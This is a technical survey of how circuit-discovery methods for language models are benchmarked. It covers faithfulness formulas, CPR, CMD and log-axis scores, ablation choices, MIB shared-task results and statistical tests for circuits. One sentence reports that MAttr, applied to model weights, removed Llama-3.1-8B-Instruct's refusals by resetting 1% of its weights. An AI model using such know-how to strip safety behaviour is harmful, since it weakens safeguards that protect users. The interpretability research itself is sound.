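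When the data mixed several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task, although the program was not given the task labels. For the harder test within tasks, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, because the program's own rule typically chose ten when only two or three variants existed. For the seven pairs that had transferred in neither direction, the groups largely matched the variants. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box puzzles landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits from these groups covered clearly different variants in four of the seven cases and showed a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random groups of the same size showed a boundary in two of the seven.

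For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution was not consistently better than random splitting. The method therefore finds large differences that a transfer matrix would also find with the right strata, and it is useful when nobody has thought of those strata. It inherits any errors in the attribution scores, and because it sorts prompts by those scores, the groups will yield different circuits almost by construction. It makes sense to use the method for exploration. The builder looks for a property that the prompts in a group share, writes new prompts with and without it, and tests these as ordinary strata.

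### Circuits for different templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied templates by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which came from one task and used many templates. They scored the edges with their own method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies an activation's average gradient by its total change between the two prompts. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results, so a steep gradient contributes little where the activation barely changes.

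Subject–verb agreement prompts require the model to choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, these prompts separated into two groups of templates, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues also report template-dependent circuits for IOI and the year-span task, and in Pythia-160M.

The design of the contrast pairs may explain part of this. In six of the 15 agreement patterns, the noun that changes between the clean prompt and its counterfactual is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", so the signal about singular or plural is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", that noun comes earlier, and attention heads have to carry the signal to the end. Patching therefore isolates a different computation in each group, even though a linguist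 would treat both as the same task.

Wu and colleagues mostly compared edges and did not fill a transfer matrix, but they describe one case of transfer. They found a circuit on the sentence about the senators and used it on the one about the teachers. On the teachers sentence, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The difference was 0.07 with that sentence's own circuit and −0.22 with the circuit from the senators sentence. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.13. This case shows that a transferred circuit can favor the wrong answer, but a single pair cannot show how often this happens.

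They then asked whether weight-sparse models merge the circuits for different templates, since such models have smaller circuits for each task. They used the models that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code. The two tasks were closing a quotation and continuing after the keyword "else" or "elif". They measured the average overlap between circuits from different templates, with each circuit containing about 5.2% of the edges.

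| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The ordinary model and the one with 3.7 million nonzero weights are the fairest comparison because they have nearly the same test loss. Between these two, sparsity did not increase the overlap between circuits for different templates on either task. Among the sparse models, this overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The sparsest models may reuse the same few components for every task, which would raise every overlap even if the templates of one task had no task-specific circuit in common.

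Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can appear in countless templates. This conclusion seems too strong for evidence that consists mainly of overlaps. Rai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same addition problems in three wordings, and each circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on every wording, so a circuit can still work when the template changes. Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but this would make a benchmark circular, because no prompt on which the circuit fails could count against it.

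### Different circuits that work alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Their main task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, measured by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. The counterfactual replaces the repeated five words with other words from the same band.

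There were four bands and a control condition that drew words from all of them in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, each time on newly drawn words, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 runs). For each model they set ACDC's threshold on the control condition and used it for every band, so differences between a model's circuits could not come from the threshold.

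Edges that occurred only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, even though the circuits' edges differed from band to band and low-frequency words produced larger circuits. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions, which swapped activations between bands, indicated that the models represent frequent and rare words interchangeably in this task. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between different edges and shared function phantom specialisation. They attribute it to redundant routes in the models, which leave a greedy method such as ACDC to choose among equally good edges based on small differences in the data. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

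A finding of no difference needs evidence that the method could have detected one. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. When the researchers then applied the same pipeline, the circuits for the two cues differed in both their edges and their function.

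Copying and recall are very different, so the control does not show that the pipeline would detect a subtle difference. Depending on the model, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy on a circuit's own band, and it could easily have missed smaller advantages. The study also did not test for specialisation at single token positions or in features inside a component.

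These results depend on edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation, which can inflate scores by up to 85 percentage points, leaves so many extra edges open that nearly every circuit may do well on every band. The transfer matrix then gives little information about the edges the method selected.

### What separates the cases

The frequency study changed the words but kept their arrangement, so the model could use the same procedure throughout, and apparently it did. In Rai and colleagues' study, the changes that broke transfer altered what the model had to find in the prompt, such as a different position in a list or a letter instead of a name. This is probably the main reason the results differ, but the methods differed too. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC and measured accuracy, while Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG and measured the logit difference. Accuracy is a less strict measure.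 On an average IOI sentence, a circuit could lose 40% of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56 and still give the right name a logit 2.1 higher than the wrong one. The discovery method also matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, on the copying task in the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Nobody has yet run both kinds of strata through one pipeline, which would be a useful first test for a new benchmark.

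Measuring edge overlap could not have settled either case. The frequency circuits worked alike despite having different edges. Among the variants that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. A pair that transfers can also overlap less than one that doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three overlapped by only 0.36, yet each scored 0.93 on the shorter sums and 0.90 on the longer ones. The circuits for three names and for filler text overlapped more, at 0.47, but transferred in neither direction.

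Overlap also needs reference points. Two random sets of 5% of the edges have an overlap of 0.026, and two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts have 0.58. An overlap of 0.45 is therefore far above chance but somewhat below what two circuits for the same variant reach. A benchmark can report these reference points alongside the overlap, but the builder should decide how to treat the strata based on transfer. The builder can pool the prompts if circuits transfer both ways; otherwise, each stratum needs its own circuit and score.

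### Searching for the worst prompts

Any list of strata covers only the properties somebody thought of. An older approach is to search directly for prompts on which a circuit fails. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the published IOI circuit can fail systematically on benign inputs and on certain types of input. These failures had not shown in the circuit's good average performance.

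A benchmark builder can use the same idea to find new strata by running the circuit and the full model on a large set of prompts, sorting the prompts by how far the two outputs differ, and reading those with the largest differences. Sorting by the raw difference is better than sorting by faithfulness, because Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad faithfulness scores on single prompts usually come from prompts on which the full model has almost no preference.

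Some prompts will rank near the top by chance, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the circuit has a weakness. But if many of the top prompts share a property, such as a certain object or a name that appears twice, the builder can write new pairs of prompts that differ only in that property. If the circuit also does worse on the new prompts that have the property, the weakness is real and the property belongs on the list of strata.

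## Scoring faithfulness across circuit sizes

Each entry in a transfer matrix is the faithfulness of one circuit at one size. Most discovery methods return a ranking of edges, and cutting the ranking at different points gives circuits of many sizes. To compare methods, a benchmark has to define faithfulness exactly, average it over prompts, and combine the results for all sizes into one score. Each of these steps can change which method scores highest.

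### The formula

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge ablated. The metric $m$ is a logit difference, the logit of the right answer to the clean prompt minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. The denominator is the effect of ablating every edge, and the numerator is the part of that effect that the circuit reverses.

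Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the counterfactual. A circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9, and a circuit with no preference between the two answers, whose logit difference is 0, scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without first subtracting the counterfactual value from each, which would give the circuit with no preference a score of 0. The two formulas agree only if total ablation leaves the model without a preference, as the IOI counterfactual with Bob roughly does. Readers therefore need to know the counterfactual before they take a faithfulness of 0.5 to mean that the circuit recovers half the model's logit difference.

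Faithfulness can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely, and a circuit that omits them can produce a larger logit difference than the full model. In the example, a logit difference of 4.2 gives a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit that keeps such heads but omits the ones they counteract can produce a lower logit difference than total ablation, and a logit difference of −3.6 gives a faithfulness of −0.1. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are unclear.

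### Averaging over prompts

The formula doesn't specify whether to average over contrast pairs before or after dividing. Define the gain as the amount by which a logit difference exceeds its fully ablated value, and suppose the model's gains on two pairs are 4 and 0.2, while the circuit's are 3.6 and −0.2. Dividing first gives 0.9 and −1, which average to −0.05. Averaging first gives (3.6 − 0.2)/(4 + 0.2) = 0.81. The circuit falls short of the model by 0.4 on both pairs, but the model has almost no preference on the second, so dividing by its small gain there greatly magnifies the shortfall.

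In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) computed both versions for the IOI circuit and found a difference in the opposite direction. Averaging the individual percentages gave substantially higher scores than the ratio of averages that Wang and colleagues had used. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and with outliers like these, the mean of ratios can take almost any value.

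Published definitions of faithfulness still differ. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) writes MIB's faithfulness as a mean of ratios, while *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) defines its own as a ratio of means. Both papers used MIB's code for their MIB results, so the actual calculations may differ less than the written formulas. A benchmark should state whether it averages before or after dividing, and averaging first is safer.

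Errors on different prompts can cancel in a ratio of averages. If the circuit's second gain were 0.6 instead of −0.2, the ratio would be 1, even though the circuit's gain would be too small on one pair and three times the model's on the other. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, with faithfulness scores having an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average, and argue that an ideal circuit's faithfulness should vary little across prompts.

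A builder can avoid both problems by measuring how far the circuit is from the model on each pair, averaging these distances, and dividing by the model's average gain:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|m(C)-m(N)|}{\left|\mathbb{E}\,[m(N)-m(\varnothing)]\right|}$$

In the example, both distances are 0.4 and the average gain is 2.1, so the deviation is 0.19. It stays at 0.19 when the second gain changes to 0.6, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

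### CPR and CMD

To score a method, MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Plotted against size, the results form a curve that ends at 1, since a circuit with all the edges is the model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best:

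$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. With measurements at only a few sizes, the trapezoidal rule approximates the areas. For each interval, it multiplies the width by the average of the heights at the two ends. Suppose a method has the following curve:

| Size | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
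|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

For CPR, the three intervals contribute 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.525, which add up to 0.895. For CMD, they contribute 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which add up to 0.195. The rule overstates CMD a little when the curve crosses 1 between two measurements, as it does here between 0.1 and 0.5. If the curve is straight there, the true area is 0.068 instead of 0.10.

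MIB has two scores because researchers use "circuit" in two senses. According to Mueller and colleagues, some mean the subgraph responsible for performing the task well, while others mean the smallest subgraph that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures. CPR rewards the first kind of circuit and CMD rewards the second, so only CMD measures faithfulness in the sense of closeness to the model.

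MIB also selects different edges for the two scores. It ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, point out. A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has six edges whose effects on the logit difference simply add up:

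+4, −3, −3, +2, +2, +2

The total is 4. For a three-edge circuit, the signed ranking selects +4, +2 and +2, which sum to 8, so the faithfulness is 2. The absolute ranking selects +4, −3 and −3, which sum to −2, so the faithfulness is −0.5. Neither circuit behaves like the model, and they share only the +4 edge.

A method's CPR and CMD in MIB's tables can therefore describe different circuits, and some pairs of values are possible only if they do. CPR is the average height of the curve and CMD is its average distance from 1, so for the same circuits CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. If both described the same circuits, CMD would have to be at least 2.2.

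### What a linear size axis hides

A circuit of randomly chosen edges usually restores almost none of the model's performance until it contains most of the model. Suppose its faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50%, then rises linearly to 1 at 100%. Its distance from 1 is then 1 over the first half of the axis and falls from 1 to 0 over the second half, so CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This is consistent with the 0.68 to 0.75 that Arad and colleagues report for random circuits in natural models. The same assumption gives a random circuit a CPR of 0.25, as Arora and colleagues also note, so a method with a CPR of 0.26 is barely better than random selection. Node attribution patching, the version of EAP that scores whole nodes, has a CPR of 0.30 or less on seven of MIB's eleven natural combinations of model and task.

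Neither score depends much on the small circuits that researchers care about most. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only 0.01 of the axis, while circuits with more than 50% of the edges, which nobody would try to read, cover half of it. For example, on GPT-2 small, method A might reach a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the edges (32 edges) and stay there, while method B might stay at 0 up to 1% and reach 1 only at 2% (650 edges). On MIB's grid of sizes, A would have a CMD of 0 and B a CMD of 0.014. Rounded to two decimal places, these scores differ by only 0.01, even though B needs a circuit twenty times larger.

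The most direct remedy is to report faithfulness at fixed circuit sizes. At a circuit size of 1%, A scores 1 and B scores 0. A single fixed size can favour one method by luck, so a benchmark should choose several sizes in advance and publish the whole curve of faithfulness against size as well.

A benchmark that caps circuit size can still report a single score. If it integrates only over circuit sizes up to 10% and divides by the width of that range, the difference between A and B rises from 0.014 to 0.14, and a random circuit gets a CMD of about 1. The cap is somewhat arbitrary, but benchmark designers can set it at the size of the largest circuit that anyone would try to explain.

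A logarithmic axis weights each tenfold increase in size equally. The range from 0.1% to 100% covers three such increases, so circuits under 1% make up a third of the score. The average height of the curve is then 1 for A and 0.62 for B, and a random circuit gets 0.05 instead of 0.25.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use such an axis in their circuit recognition score (CRS):

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

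The weight $w_j$ is the spacing of the measured sizes $\ell_j$ on the logarithmic axis, and the cap at 1 removes any reward for exceeding the model. Two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base differ at small circuit sizes. In one, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour, while in the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components and then rises above 1.

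| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Late, overshooting | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

CPR and CMD both rank the late curve above the early one, while CRS ranks the early curve higher by a clear margin. A drawback of the cap is that a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 gets the same credit as one with a faithfulness of 1. Computing CMD on the logarithmic axis would suit a benchmark of explanations better, because faithfulness above 1 would still count as an error.

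Arora and colleagues also use a logarithmic axis, but they replace the logit difference with the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the clean answer to the counterfactual one. Their compactness score averages this share across circuit sizes. The share can't exceed 1, so very high values at some sizes can't make up for failures at others. However, unlike the logit difference, it doesn't reflect effects too small to change which answer the circuit prefers.

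On a logarithmic axis, the choice of smallest circuit size matters. Lowering the minimum from 0.1% to 0.01% would give the added circuits a quarter of the weight in the score. Such small percentages may also be meaningless for coarse units such as nodes. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes, counting the input as one, so 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of them are all less than one node. A benchmark for node circuits should start at one node.

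### The ablation is part of the task

All these scores assume a fixed way of switching off the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define it:

- the granularity of the graph, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement values;
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some;
- whether the intervention destroys the clean signal or restores it;
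- whether it acts on the circuit or on everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two matched on all six methodological choices. Some seemingly technical choices change what the test measures. When researchers run the clean prompt and ablate every edge outside the circuit, the clean signal travels only through the circuit. When they instead run the counterfactual prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, components outside the circuit can receive the restored signal and pass it on, so the circuit's score can include their contribution.

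Their main experiment kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but their score of 87% came from ablating nodes, with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found that:

- ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores;
- resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes;
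- ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the scores;
- under mean ablation, the score rose steadily with the number of prompts that went into the mean;
- sentences that name the giver first scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.

The test that best fits the circuit specified by Wang and colleagues ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Under this test, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that seeing this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

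They then used compiled models to check whether there is a correct circuit independent of the test. One was a Tracr model that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that were "x". An edge runs from the model's input to the attention head that computes this fraction. The head uses only the token positions from this edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces them with identical values, and the model still works without the edge. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit has to include the edge.

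Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference for three discovery methods that rely on resample ablation, so none of the methods could match it completely. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the resample-ablation circuit and made all three methods work on edges. All three then recovered the reference perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses its input. The earlier low scores were therefore partly due to the choice of reference rather than the methods.

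The same question arises for natural models. In IOI, the model must recognise that a name should come next and then choose the right one. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want both steps in the circuit, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice of name. Either is reasonable, but a benchmark has to use the same one for the reference, the discovery methods and the test.

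MIB's results suggest how much a circuit's score can worsen when discovery and testing use different ablations. MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual activations. In Arad and colleagues' tables, EAP has a lower (better) CMD on all eleven combinations of task and natural model when it uses counterfactual activations for discovery too, instead of averages. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD is 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages. On the artificial model, whose circuit is known, averages did slightly better (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73), so some of the advantage on natural models may come from matching the test rather than from finding better circuits. One artificial model isn't enough evidence to establish this, but a benchmark could check it by scoring the same circuits under a second ablation.

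Later work supports the main finding. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that source-level tests inflate scores. They also note that different combinations of method and metric detect different sets of heads on IOI, and that none recovers the full known circuit.

### How the methods rank

In their original comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved attribution patching, that edge circuits did better than node circuits, and that UGS, which learns a mask, also performed well. The advantage of integrated gradients depends on the metric. In the later tables by Arad and colleagues, EAP-IG has a higher CPR than plain EAP on all eleven combinations, but a better (lower) CMD on only four, with four ties. Its better average CMD is due entirely to IOI in Qwen-2.5, where it scores 0.02 and plain EAP scores 0.15. Edge circuits also don't always do better than node circuits.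 On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge version.

In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task on MIB, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Its sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, so the slow mask training begins near a good solution. A hybrid averages the results of all four methods.

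Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. They noticed that some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, which suggests noise. They therefore recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges and filled the rest by absolute score. In the six-edge example, reserving two of three places gives +4, +2 and −3. These sum to 3, so the faithfulness is 0.75, much closer to 1 than with either of MIB's rankings. Finally, they used integer linear programming to optimise the whole set of edges instead of adding edges greedily.

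Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. The table shows results on the hidden test set for the three combinations that the teams covered best:

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
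| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

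Arad and colleagues single out the hybrid ensemble for its CPR and the improved edge selection for its CMD, and conclude that there is no clear winner. The praise for the edge selection seems generous. In the published CMD table, it beats the best older method on only two of the nine combinations it covers, each time by 0.01, and on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it scores 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. That task has only 50 test prompts, so chance could play a large part. Most methods' CMD scores on IOI are now so close to 0 that two decimal places barely separate them, which is another reason to measure small circuits separately. The competition also didn't compare how much compute the methods use, and many entries are missing from its tables.

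*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a newer method that changes how gradients pass backwards through a transformer's components. Compared with the methods in the original MIB paper, RelP had the lowest average CMD on three tasks and the second-lowest on the other two, over three runs on Llama-3.1.

The biggest change on the leaderboard came in September 2026 with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), by Arora and colleagues. At each training step, MAttr draws a random circuit size, softly keeps that many of the highest-rated components, replaces the rest with counterfactual activations, and adjusts the ratings to improve the circuit's output. This produces one ranking that should work at every size. MAttr's edge version took first place with an average score of 5.6, while the runner-up scored 1.95.

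### Circuits that outperform the model

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits restore more than five times the effect that ablation removes from the model. Their CMD would be at least 4.6, compared with 0.75 for random circuits, so the circuits at the top of the leaderboard match the full model's behavior much less closely than random ones do.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for MAttr's released node circuits on the public test set and compared those circuits with ones from their own method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner rates components by patching sets of them together, so that a head and its backup can count jointly. Across MIB's twelve combinations, with addition and subtraction counted separately, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead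 came from overshoot.

A competing team made the comparison, and it doesn't show that MAttr ranks components badly. MAttr's faithfulness rises earlier than JuntaLearner's, so it also has the higher CRS, which gives no credit for overshoot. MAttr probably overshoots because Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference, and the easiest way to exceed the full model's logit difference is to leave out components that oppose the right answer. Training MAttr to match the model's output instead might remove most of the overshoot.

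CPR values above 2 were common before MAttr. On IOI, EAP-IG reaches 3.20 in Gemma-2 2B and the hybrid ensemble reaches 2.43 in GPT-2 small. The heads that push against the correct name are part of how GPT-2 small handles IOI sentences, so a circuit without them is an incomplete explanation, but leaving them out raises CPR.

High CPR can still be useful to someone who wants to control a behaviour, because a strong effect then matters more than a close match to the full model. Arora and colleagues also applied MAttr to a model's weights and found that resetting 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their base-model values was enough to remove refusals. A benchmark of explanations should rank methods by CMD, preferably on a logarithmic axis, and list CPR separately as a measure of performance.

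The two aims differ most on prompts that the model gets wrong. A faithful circuit should repeat the model's mistakes. A circuit that answers these prompts correctly can raise its CPR, but it no longer explains the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores MIB circuits separately on correct and incorrect answers. Llama-3.1 8B gets 122 of the 586 public test questions in ARC Challenge wrong, and Gemma-2 2B gets 261 of the 1,188 in ARC Easy wrong, so the model errs on more than a fifth of the prompts behind each of these scores.

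## Testing a circuit in more than one way

Every faithfulness score so far comes from one kind of experiment, ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring the output. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D. C gives the right answer if it receives a signal from A or B, and D has no effect on the answer. If a discovery method returns A, C and D, that circuit's faithfulness is 1, although it omits B, which the model also uses, and includes D, which it doesn't need. To find such errors, a benchmark needs additional evaluation views, meaning other kinds of test.

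### Necessity, completeness and minimality

A necessity test turns the experiment around. It ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - f(N\setminus C)$$

Here $f$ is faithfulness, $N$ is the full model and $N\setminus C$ is the model with the circuit's edges ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 under total ablation. If the model without the circuit has a logit difference of −2.4, its faithfulness is 0.1 and the circuit's necessity is 0.9.

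A low necessity score usually means the model has another route to the answer. The invented circuit gets a high score because A and B both depend on C. If A and B each led directly to the output, a circuit containing only A would have a necessity score of 0.

The test can mislead in both directions. Backup heads can make the usual heads look unnecessary. Some components, such as the first MLP block in GPT-2 small, affect the output on almost any prompt, so any circuit that contains one will look necessary.

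Completeness is the test that exposed the naive IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues required that the circuit and the model respond in the same way when both lose the same parts. For every set $K$ of the circuit's nodes, this difference should be small:

$$\left|\,m(C\setminus K) - m(N\setminus K)\,\right|$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. In the invented model, removing A stops the circuit from working, but the model carries on through B. The test therefore reveals that B is missing. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, so in practice researchers sample subsets or search for damaging ones. A longer search tends to find a larger difference, so a benchmark has to give every circuit the same search budget.

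Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Removing D changes nothing, so D should go. Redundancy complicates this test. In a circuit of A, B and C, removing either A or B alone also changes nothing, but removing both breaks the circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore accepted a node if they could find a set of nodes $K$ whose removal made the node matter, as removing B does for A.

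### Hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out that the tests of Wang and colleagues have no reference distribution, a set of comparison results that shows which values are unusual. Without one, it is unclear how small a difference must be for a circuit to count as complete or an edge as superfluous. Shi and colleagues proposed three strict tests with explicit null hypotheses.

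The equivalence test compares the task scores $s$ of the circuit and the model on each prompt:

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\le\epsilon, \qquad \Delta = s(C(x),y)-s(N(x),y)$$

With the tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit should outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. This criterion ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half passes.

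The independence test is a strict test of whether the circuit is necessary. If the circuit contains all the information that matters for the task, the model's scores without it should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and use a permutation test to check whether it exceeds chance. A model without the circuit can get every prompt wrong and still fail this test if its scores are higher on the prompts where the full model's are higher.

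For minimality, they measure how much the score changes when the circuit loses one edge $e$:

$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,s(C(x),y)-s(C\setminus e\,(x),y)\,\right|$$

To measure this change for a useless edge, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. They do this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than. The null hypothesis is that removing $e$ has a larger effect than removing a random added edge in more than 90% of cases. If the test rejects this hypothesis, $e$ is unnecessary. They correct for the number of edges tested.

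Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. The two from Tracr models gave the results they had hoped for. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, passed independence and minimality but not equivalence. The Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, the two best-known circuits in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

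Shi and colleagues then removed edges from these two circuits, starting with the least important. The Greater-Than circuit was just as faithful after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little effect. Using published circuits as reference answers can therefore be misleading, because a discovery method that returned only the useful half of the Greater-Than circuit would have a recall of about 0.5.

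A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear departure from the ideal, so it is easier to pass with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure. A benchmark that uses these tests has to fix the number of prompts, and it could include deliberately damaged circuits to check that the tests reject them.

### Random circuits of equal size

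Few circuits would pass such strict tests, so Shi and colleagues also developed two flexible ones that compare a candidate circuit with random circuits. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has a given number of edges. The candidate passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The test gets harder as the random circuits grow, because a large one may contain the whole candidate.

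All four discovered circuits did far better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. A circuit can therefore fail every strict test even when it does much better than chance.

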